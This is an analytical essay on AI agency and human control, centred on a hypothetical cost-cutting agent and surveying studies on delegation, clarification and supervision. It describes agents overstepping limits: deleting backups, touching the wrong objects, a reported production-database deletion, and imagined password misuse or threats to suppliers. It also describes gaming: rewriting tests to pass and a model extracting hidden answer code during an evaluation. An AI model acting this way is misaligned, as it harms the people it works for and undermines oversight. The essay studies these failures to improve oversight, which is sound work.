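| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

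For the straight path, the difference of about 6.85 means odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. For the path with the switch, the figure of 30.3 depends on allowing agents to change goals along the way. Without that allowance, it rises to 92.1 and the device hypothesis is favoured, although the triangle's movement is the same. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence and call their definition relative, because whether something counts as an agent depends on what the observer knows and which explanations she has available.

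A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a mechanism ("if the room is colder than the setting, heat it") or by its goal ("keep the room near the setting"). A mechanical description of the coding agent would have to list billions of weights, while "it is trying to get the test to pass" takes a few words and predicts most of what happens. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network reacts to a position without searching ahead, but saying that it wants to win is far easier than describing its mechanism. By this definition, the coding agent is very probably an agent.

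The comparison can also help identify which goal a system is pursuing. Suppose the coding agent rewrites the test to accept wrong answers instead of fixing the faulty program. The programmer's goal was to fix the program, but the goal of making the test pass explains the log much better. A short log may fit both goals, just as the triangle's early steps often fitted several balloons.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly could pass for something trying to stop the water. They propose a counterfactual test instead, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would be no different if the pipe were wider.

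They illustrate the criterion with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the chosen side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The experimenter can also change how slippery the ice is. The criterion counts a variable as a decision if its rule responds to such changes, as the mouse's rule for choosing a side does.

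To separate the goal from the means, the experimenter cuts a variable off from its later effects and checks whether the decision rule still responds to it. She could tell the coding agent, for example, that the test no longer indicates whether the program works. An agent that was using the test as evidence should then stop trying to pass it. If this one still does whatever makes the test pass, its goal was a passing test rather than a working program.

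An existing thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' criterion. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room gets cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts, but the finished policy is frozen and generally doesn't.

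Unlike the thermostat, the coding agent can adapt to some changes without retraining, even though its weights are frozen. MacDermott and colleagues note that language models can learn some things from the prompt, and the harness keeps adding new results to the context. If the usual command for running the tests stops working and an error message shows this, a competent coding agent will try another command. It won't respond to a change that never reaches its context, but Kenton and colleagues make the same allowance for people, who adapt only if someone suitably informs them. The model and harness together therefore seem to meet the criterion, at least for changes that the harness passes on.

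The agent can work flexibly to repair the program and still be the programmer's tool. She told it to make the repair, and if she tells it to translate the manual tomorrow, it will work just as flexibly on that. MacDermott and colleagues call this flexibility retargetability and list it among the dimensions of agency, but it also makes a tool useful to whoever holds it. Kenton and colleagues remark that even humans may be "almost perfectly agentic in some contexts, while manipulable like tools in others".

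In one of their failed examples, they applied their method to a game in which a human and a robot share a single goal, and the algorithm attributed all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as an error, since there are plainly two decision-makers, and hope to correct it. The example shows that we can learn little about who is deciding from the goal alone, because a system could serve its user's purpose perfectly and still make half the decisions.

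### Agency in degrees

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung places each system on five dimensions instead of looking for a single dividing line. Dung does not assume that the results add up to one quantity, so a system may be more of an agent in some respects and less in others. The last column of the table below applies these dimensions to the manager's overnight system, which is not one of Dung's cases.

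| Dimension | What raises it | The overnight system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking the same outcome in many situations, and weighing actions by their expected results | Kept working towards the target when the first cuts fell short |
| Autonomy | Starting without a prompt, learning, and developing goals the designer did not intend | Waited for an instruction, then ran alone on learned behaviour |
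| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's mediation | Its deletions took effect while the manager slept |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | Combined several measures in one night |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons and revising them | In dispute |

A thermostat would score near zero on planning and intentionality. A chatbot might match the overnight system on several rows but have almost no efficacy, because somebody else has to act on its text. Dung says the same about language models without additions, and the harness supplies the efficacy they lack.

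The argument from origination concerns intentionality and the upper end of autonomy. But the backups disappeared because the system was persistent, could combine several steps and had permission to delete files. The company would have lost the same files even if the system had scored zero on intentionality. Someone who cares about moral status or blame has good reason to study the last row, but the other rows matter more for deciding what to connect to a cloud account.

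Dung and Fernández-Macías also seem to disagree about trained-in aims. Dung considers a system more autonomous when it develops goals its designer didn't intend, just as a cat is more autonomous when it acquires new preferences. Fernández-Macías would presumably treat the same goals as failures in how people set up the system. They could agree on the flattering language model's behaviour and history but still disagree about whether an unintended aim is a fault in an instrument or an early form of having one's own goals, and no experiment described so far would settle that.

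Timaite and Castelle would reject the whole table because, in *Agents Without Agency*, they dispute that agency is purely a property of an individual. The table partly supports them, since the system's efficacy would fall sharply if the IT department withdrew one permission, even if the model stayed the same. But the system would keep its persistence and its grasp of what a backup is, so at least part of the profile belongs to the system rather than its surroundings.

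The profile is likely to change. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, argues that agency widens what AI systems can do and is also central to how they become more intelligent, because they learn by acting. If that is right, developers who want better models will keep increasing their agency, whether or not they call them tools.

### Checking a particular agent

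A reviewer can find out whether the user's goal governs what a system does, but she probably can't establish that the system has no goals of its own, because that depends so much on definitions.

The simplest check is to change the assignment mid-run. After the system has begun to cut the bill, the manager tells it to drop that task and tighten the account's security instead. If it stops shrinking the storage, the shrinking depended on her goal. If it continues, the reviewer should try to find out why. An ordinary explanation, such as an old instruction left in the context, is more likely than a hidden goal of its own. The reviewer can also separate a means from its end, as with the broken test, and see which one the system pursues.

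Aims instilled by training may never conflict with the job at hand, so finding them requires a wider search. The reviewer should give the agent many unrelated assignments and look for behavior that recurs in all of them, such as flattering reports or requests for more access than the job needs. If the developer might publish the weights, this search also has to cover several harnesses.

An agent that passes is a good instrument in the ordinary sense, because it does what its user wants. That is mostly good when the agent is a hosted product with known customers, but anyone can use a model with open weights. By the refusal test, the purest instrument would be a model that never declines a task, and such a model would delete a stranger's backups as readily as the manager's. A developer can train a model to decline such requests, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can try to train it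 to stop refusing.

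## Asking who chooses the steps

An agent can pass every check on its goals and still make nearly all the decisions in a night's work. To find out who chose the steps, a reviewer has to read the log turn by turn and ask whether anything the operations manager typed determined each choice.

### The night, turn by turn

On the first turn, the harness sends the model "cut our cloud bill by a fifth" and a list of the external functions it may call. The model requests the latest invoice, and the harness fetches it and adds it to the context. The invoice is for $50,000, so the model works towards a projected bill of $40,000 a month. This target already settles what counts as success, though the manager might have meant a fifth off the yearly total, or a saving that would last through the busy season.

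Next, the model requests a list of machines with their usage records. The account holds the customer website, some test servers and the payroll system, and the instruction doesn't specify which of them can be cut. The model includes them all, and counts a machine as idle if its processor has been less than 5% busy for two weeks. Eleven machines meet that rule. A server used only to run payroll once a month would meet it too. The harness switches off the eleven machines and returns a new projection of $43,900.

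Moving two years of logs to cheaper storage saves $2,300 a month and brings the projection down to $41,600. Retrieving a file from that storage can take hours, so the company will be slower to investigate its next fault. No easy savings remain, and the bill is still $1,600 above the target. The system could report that it had saved about a sixth without destroying anything, and leave the user to decide about the rest. Instead it deletes the old backups, which saves another $1,800 but gives up some of the company's protection against a disk failure. At $39,800 the model marks the task complete and the harness ends the loop. Stopping there was also a decision, since a more cautious system would have stopped one turn earlier.

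The manager decided how much to save, and the system decided everything else, including unimportant details such as the order in which to read the usage records. The number of decisions each made is a poor measure of control, because most decisions in any piece of work are trivial.

### Why a longer instruction would not have fixed it

Writing more instructions would help the manager less than one would hope, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. For economists who study how one person can get another to act on their behalf, the ideal arrangement is a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the other party receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars concluded decades ago that people can almost never write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday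 and I'll pay you $200" is incomplete, because the parties presumably don't intend delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to the reward functions that designers give to learning systems, and they call errors in those functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Most of their reasons also apply to an instruction typed at the end of a working day. The manager didn't think of backups. Trying to think of everything and write it down might have taken her longer than cutting the bill herself. Some of what she wanted, such as "don't delete anything we'll miss", is hard to state in a form that anyone could check. And it can be sensible to leave a gap on purpose and fill it once she knows how much the first round of cuts has saved.

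People manage with incomplete contracts because law and culture supply implied terms. A new employee given the same seven words would probably ask before deleting backups, because he knows what they are for and that people who lose them get into trouble. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build systems that could fill gaps in the same way. Language models have since learned much about these customs from text, and the model behind the manager's agent could no doubt explain well why companies keep backups. It is less clear whether that knowledge affects what the agent does when it is $1,600 short of a target.

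*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. The same request could therefore be underspecified at one company but not at another whose harness also supplies a written policy on backups. Read strictly, the definition covers almost every request, but a gap in a request matters only if the user would care how the system filled it.

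### How much of the program the model determines

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of a program's flow the model determines. The scale describes what the developer's code leaves for the model to decide, unlike Feng and colleagues' five roles, which describe how involved the user is. The last column below applies the scale to the cloud bill. In the third level's name, "tool" means an external function, as it does in software.

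| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine | On the cloud bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the flow | The whole program | Summarises the invoice |
| Router | Which prewritten path the program takes | How each path works | Sorts invoices into "normal" and "too high" |
| Tool call | How functions run, including their inputs | What functions do | Picks the server for a shutdown command |
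| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist | The manager's overnight system |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | Nothing | Writes and runs its own clean-up program |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people take on more risk as they hand over more control. From product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, they collected claims about agents and identified 14 values that agents might serve or harm. They then considered how higher levels of autonomy would affect each value. They expect both gains and losses for some, such as efficiency, but growing risk for privacy, safety and security. One mistake can lead to others over a long chain of steps, and operations that are safe individually may do harm in combination. Guardrails cover only what people foresaw, and the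 system can create processes outside them. Developers control which code the agent can reach at the first four levels, so they can close off a dangerous route, but they lose that ability at the fifth.

As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend systems that leave people some control.

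Mitchell and colleagues reason from kinds of failure and don't measure how often any of them happens. The scope of their prohibition on fully autonomous agents also depends on which of two definitions one uses. Their table puts any system that creates and executes new code at the top level, but elsewhere they describe full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". The prohibition covers an ordinary coding agent that writes a short test program inside a sealed container under the first definition, but not under the second. The second is easier to defend, and under it, whether an agent is fully autonomous depends as much on its constraints as on the code it writes and runs.

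The scale also leaves out permissions. If the manager's multi-step agent has a function that deletes production data, it can do more damage than a fully autonomous agent working on a copy of the account. The claim that risk rises as people give up control is most plausible when the two systems have the same access.

### The right to decide and the choice that takes effect

The manager could have intervened at any point in the night, so in one sense she was in control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives an economic model of this situation that distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens.

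In their model, a principal and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. (They call the subordinate the agent. "Delegate" avoids confusion here.) Some projects are so bad that picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the delegate does so with probability *e*. The principal holds formal authority, so if she is informed she picks her favourite. If she is not informed but the delegate is, he proposes *his* favourite and she approves it, because anything she substituted might be worse. The delegate's choice therefore takes effect with probability

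(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the system is well informed about the cloud account, with *e* = 0.9. If the manager has studied the account too, so that *E* = 0.9, her choice takes effect with probability 0.9 and the system's with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With the remaining probability of 0.01, neither knows enough and nothing happens. If she is busy and *E* drops to 0.1, the system's choice takes effect with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its real authority has grown ninefold, although her job, her password and her right to refuse haven't changed.

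Whether this hurts her depends on how well the two parties' preferences match. Let *B* be what the principal gains from her own favourite project, and let α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, be the share of *B* that she can expect from the delegate's favourite. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they both prefer the same project. Before the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

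*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

With a perfect match (α = 1), the drop in *E* from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the principal's expected gain only from 0.99*B* to 0.91*B*, and only because it is now more likely that neither party knows enough to act. With α = 0.5, the same drop lowers her expected gain from 0.945*B* to 0.505*B*, even though the system has exactly as much real authority in both cases. The corresponding term for the delegate, β, is the share of his own best payoff that he can expect when the principal's choice goes through.

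In the model, the principal investigates until the marginal effort of becoming better informed equals the marginal benefit, (1 − α*e*)*B*. At *e* = 0.9, that benefit is 0.55*B* if α is 0.5, but only 0.1*B* if α is 1. If a better AI model raises *e* to 0.99, the second figure falls to 0.01*B*. So a user who trusts a capable system has a good reason to stop checking. Aghion and Tirole take α as given, but a real user has to guess it. After twenty good nights, the manager may put α close to 1, even though the system may face a choice on the twenty-first where the two of them differ.

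Part of the model doesn't carry over to software. Aghion and Tirole's delegate has private benefits, such as an easier job or a better career, and he puts in less effort when his boss is likely to overrule him. An AI agent presumably doesn't get discouraged. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly point out that employees have their own interests, while an AI system in principle has only the goal its designer gave it. But α can fall below 1 without any rival interest, because the stated goal left something out.

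The overnight system also differs from the basic model in that it acts before the principal has approved its proposal. This is closer to a variant that Aghion and Tirole call *contingent delegation*, in which the delegate goes ahead without approval and the principal can reverse his decision afterwards at a cost, which she does only if she stands to gain more than that cost. Restarting a server takes a few minutes, so in the morning the manager can still overrule the system's decisions about servers with little loss. But if no other copies of the deleted backups exist, she cannot restore them, and her formal authority over that decision ended when the harness carried out the deletion.

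### Tools have always chosen means

This need not be a problem for the view that agents are instruments, because ordinary tools also choose steps. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, chooses which instructions to use, their order, and which redundant code to drop. An autopilot chooses how to move an aircraft's control surfaces, and a route planner chooses the roads. Few programmers could explain all of a compiler's choices, but people don't conclude from this that programmers have lost control of their programs.

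The defender can go further and argue that delegating the means usually increases control. A pilot who had to correct for every gust by hand would have less attention left for where the aircraft is going. A manager who had to approve each request to read a usage record would save less, or give up. She wanted to control the bill, and the system gave her more control over it than the spreadsheet did. A client who asks an architect for a house for four people leaves thousands of choices open and is still the client. Aghion and Tirole's arithmetic supports this, since at α = 1 the system can make most of the choices and the user loses almost nothing.

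Developers describe their products in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), agents work out the steps while people set the goals, supply context, judge the results and take responsibility. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in that description, but its figures suggest that users accept this division of work. A model estimated how long the work requested by a sample of users of Codex, the company's coding agent, would take a person. The share of sampled users who made at least one request for more than eight hours of work rose from just above zero in December 2025 to over 25% in May 2026. These figures count requests and don't show whether the agent completed the work.

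This reply works against anyone who only counts the system's decisions, but it depends on the user having little preference among the means that would achieve the end.

### When a means settles something else

A compiler comes close to meeting that condition because it has to preserve what the program does. Even so, compilers have sometimes removed a step that erases a password from memory, because erasing it doesn't change the program's output. The compiler's designers saw this as a choice of means, but the programmer had written the line specifically to erase the password. An autopilot works within limits set by engineers, and a route planner chooses among public roads. In these cases somebody has already narrowed down the means, whereas an agent may use any means its credentials allow.

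Suppose the manager's system had left the backups alone. Cloud companies often give discounts to customers who commit for several years, so it might have signed a three-year commitment at $40,000 a month. The bill would fall by exactly a fifth, but the company would owe $1.44 million. The system might instead have found an administrator's saved password and used it to get into a subsidiary's account that was wasting money, or written to a supplier threatening to leave unless the price came down. Each step is a way to lower the bill, but it would also determine how much debt the company takes on, who has access to what, or how the company treats the firms it works with. The manager may have strong views on all of these matters, and she doesn't have the authority to decide some of them herself.

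Whether a step counts as a means depends on how much of the end someone has stated. If a manager asks an agent to "cut our cloud bill by a fifth", deleting backups is a means to that goal, but it sacrifices something else she wants. A workable test is whether the user would have vetoed the step if she had known about it. Nobody can apply this test perfectly in advance, partly because users often don't know what they think of an option until someone asks. But a reviewer can look for steps that are hard to reverse, spend money, extend the system's access or affect outsiders, because users are most likely to have wanted a say in those.

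A defender can still call the system a tool with too many permissions. But the reply about compilers was meant to show that she controlled what happened because she set the goal, and calling the system a tool doesn't show that.

### Ask, guess or overreach

Incomplete instructions would matter much less if agents reliably stopped to ask at such points. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether they do.

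Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, ran the experiment closest to the manager's night. They took 69 kinds of routine work on a company's software and servers, such as deleting old code branches or shortening how long a system keeps its logs, and based each on a documented incident, security flaw or known behaviour of the software. For each task, they wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 variants from it. The 32 versions combined four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of certainty about the target and two levels of potential damage, for 2,208 prompts in all. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of a task. Five combinations of model and harness attempted the tasks with approval prompts switched off, and a program compared the system's state before and after each run.

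Depending on the combination, agents touched the wrong object or did more than the task required in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Among runs in which the agent acted, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. (The abstract gives this higher range as a share of "runs", without that condition.) Agents did worst when the instruction was vague about the target. When it named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs with an action were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase like "the old one" and several objects could match, only 8.6% were.

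Agents acted about as often when the damage from a mistake would reach shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while a larger risk does not.

How often agents asked a question depended on both the model and the harness. In the OpenCode harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from whether the harness offers a ready-made function for questioning the user, though they didn't test this separately.

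They also found that agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs on jobs like managing work tickets, but in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring. The agents were equally free to act without approval in all of these runs, so the level of autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. The infrastructure figure comes from few tasks, and two of the three models were small. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Ji and colleagues describe the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent working on a company's test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. The user had meant the work to stay in the test environment, but nothing in the instruction enforced that.

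In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of gap in an agent's instructions matters most. They ran five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions with something ambiguous or missing. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Given complete instructions, agents finished the task and kept to its constraints in 76.5% of runs. The table shows the results when one kind of information was missing.

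| Missing from the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

An agent often asks about a missing goal because it gets in the way of the work, but it almost never asks about a missing constraint, since it can finish the job about as often without one. The 4.7% needs careful interpretation because the scoring program applied rules that nobody had told the agent about, and the researchers had deliberately placed forbidden functions and data within reach. The figure shows how little protection an unstated rule provides, such as the manager's rule about backups, and isn't evidence of disobedience.

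Huang and colleagues estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped by substituting results from the complete version of each task. Success would have risen by 24.1 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points where the constraints were missing. They also found that finished work may not always reveal how the agent produced it. In one task, a DeepSeek model produced twelve byte-for-byte identical reports on website traffic, although the agent had opened secret material in some of those runs.

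Some agents readily ask questions when someone can answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from long tasks to make 285 incomplete ones, and gave agents a function for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing part. GPT-5.2 used it in 97% of runs on one set of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it on a set of software repairs. Answers helped, but not as much as having the original instructions. On the first set, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete tasks at least once in three attempts without the function, 78% with it, and 100% with the original instructions.

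Pu and colleagues then changed only a note about the user. When the note described a supervisor waiting to answer questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, the model asked 124, and the benefit from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points of partial credit. A deployer who adds such a line to spare the manager interruptions also lets the system make more of her decisions, and she may never learn that the line exists.

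A general request to "ask if unsure" may not be enough either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training the models on when and how to ask worked better. The study covered question answering, where a wrong guess produces a wrong answer but doesn't delete anything.

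An agent can also state an assumption and proceed, instead of asking or guessing silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes research agents that handle vague queries this way from those that ask and those that show no sign of having noticed a gap. Stating the assumption is often good enough for a written report, because the reader can reject it. With the backups, the manager would not see the log entry "assumed backups older than a year are not needed" until the morning, after they had been deleted.

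For a hosted agent, a deployer can act on these results fairly easily by writing the standing constraints into the harness, providing a function for asking questions, and making the agent wait for an answer before steps that are hard to reverse. Only part of this helps a developer who is considering releasing a model's weights. The gap between Haiku and DeepSeek in the same harness suggests that readiness to ask depends at least partly on the model, so that part would be released with the weights. The weights would not include the function for asking or the list of constraints, so the developer should also test the model on incomplete instructions in a harness without either, and count how often it takes a step that the user would have vetoed.

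## Asking whether the user can still follow and correct the work

A user can still control a system that chooses nearly every step, if she can follow what it does and correct it. For example, a driver who accepts a route planner's directions all day can still see the road and take a different one whenever she likes.

This kind of control comes in degrees and has four parts. A user may be able to *foresee* roughly what the system will do, *notice* what it is doing, *stop* it, and *undo* what it has done. On the night of the cloud bill, the operations manager could foresee very little because nobody had a list of steps when she went home. She could have stopped the system with one click, but she was asleep and noticed nothing until morning. Afterwards, she could restart the servers but not recover the backups.

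Strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Suppose the IT department sets the cloud account to keep deleted files for seven days. The manager foresees no more than before and sleeps just as long, but she now has a week to notice the missing backups and restore them. If the account erased files immediately, an alert on her phone would help much less, since she would only learn what she had already lost.

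### Control without constant attention

Much of the careful thinking about unattended machines comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments have demanded "meaningful human control" over lethal force without a detailed theory of what it means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply one. They first argue that control requires more than a person in the loop. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but she may not know what she is approving or be able to influence the parts that matter.

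Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires if the process that led to the action is the person's own and would have responded to strong reasons against the action. A man with a severe phobia of open spaces may lack this control, because he can see that he should go out and help someone in the street and still not go. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include any machine through which people act, and they arrive at two necessary conditions for control.

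The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to changes in the relevant human reasons and in the facts that bear on them. One example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures without a mistake, but it relied on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures contained, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

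The overnight system's rule for idle machines has the same weakness. A machine that is less than 5% busy for two weeks is usually dispensable, but the rule would also pick out a server that runs payroll once a month, just as a husky in the snow was mistaken for a wolf. A good result on one night therefore doesn't show that a system tracks anybody's reasons. To find out, a reviewer has to change the facts and run the assignment again, for example by adding a note that payroll runs tomorrow and checking whether the system still switches the server off.

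The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses the system and who properly understands what it can do and what is morally at stake in using it. That person need not be paying attention when things go wrong. A drunk driver is in no state to control the car, but is still responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether an aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

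Tracing depends on whether the manager, or somebody else, understood beforehand what the system might do, not on whether she was awake. She knew what the company needed but not that the system could delete backups. The IT department knew about the permissions but had never seen the assignment, and the developer knew how the model tended to behave but nothing about the company. Because the understanding was divided among them, tracing may well fail even though all three were competent.

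This account defends the instrument reading better than the observation that the user set the goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people can and should combine high autonomy with human control, so a long unattended run doesn't by itself move control to the system. But a defender still needs evidence about tracking and tracing to show that control stayed with a human. The account also allows control by somebody other than the user. If the system refused to delete records that the law requires the company to keep, it would be tracking the legislators' reasons rather than the manager's. And human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because people can have bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliable the tracking must be and whose reasons are relevant, so two reviewers could apply their conditions to the same agent and disagree.

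### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual figure for how long agents can work is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR gives each agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

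GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite's hardest tasks had become too easy. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them would take a person 8 hours or longer.

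The shorter values are uncertain too. Human completion times are noisy, and METR (2026) suggested in March that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

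A horizon for software is also a poor guide to other work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. At that ratio, a five-hour software horizon would correspond to roughly three to eight minutes.

METR revised the measure again in November 2026, in a report whose title describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none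 of the results useful. The manager's assignment contained both kinds of work, since a program can check whether the projected bill has fallen by a fifth, but deciding whether the company can spare its old backups takes judgement.

These figures don't measure how long people leave agents alone. A horizon measures what an agent can do, in the hours a person would need for the same work. METR says agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a user might watch an agent for the whole hour it takes to finish a five-hour task. A much weaker agent might run unwatched all night and fail.

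The tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. On Naam's reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas on METR's chart, Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on 4-hour tasks. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's correction for ambiguous requests and faulty software, so the exact gap is debatable. But METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and a deployer who uses only the horizon to decide how long to leave an agent unsupervised will probably leave it too long.

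### How closely people watch

The most detailed evidence on actual supervision comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its coding agent. The study measured *turns*, each lasting from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand took under 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026, though their length then fell somewhat. Anthropic compares this with METR's five hours and concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, while acknowledging that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The gap is weak evidence for that conclusion because METR's figure measures task difficulty, while Anthropic's measures elapsed time.

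Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as learned trust. New users check every action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Consistent with this, between August and December the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Approving every action may not have achieved much anyway, if users were clicking "yes" by reflex.

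The same numbers could also occur if oversight had lapsed. A user who has turned off approval prompts can only step in by interrupting, so she could interrupt more often while supervising less overall. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt sets off around 10 actions on average. If experienced users interrupt one turn in eleven, that is roughly one interruption for every 110 actions. Some interruptions have little to do with oversight, since 17% of those in the earlier study happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it, so part of the rise in interruptions may come from which users stayed rather than from what they learned.

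Trust also reduces checking in Aghion and Tirole's model, whether or not the system deserves it. The session data can't separate deserved trust from undeserved trust, but a company could test for the difference among its own staff. It could plant out-of-scope requests in a test copy of its systems, such as a request to delete a customer database during a job on the website, and record how many its staff catch before the harness carries them out. Experienced users have learned to supervise if they catch as many as new users with fewer clicks, and have stopped supervising if they catch fewer.

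People also seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision would be most useful. When Anthropic studied individual calls to external functions by agents that its customers build, people were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that sorted the calls sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none. But customers may also review work in ways that Anthropic can't observe.

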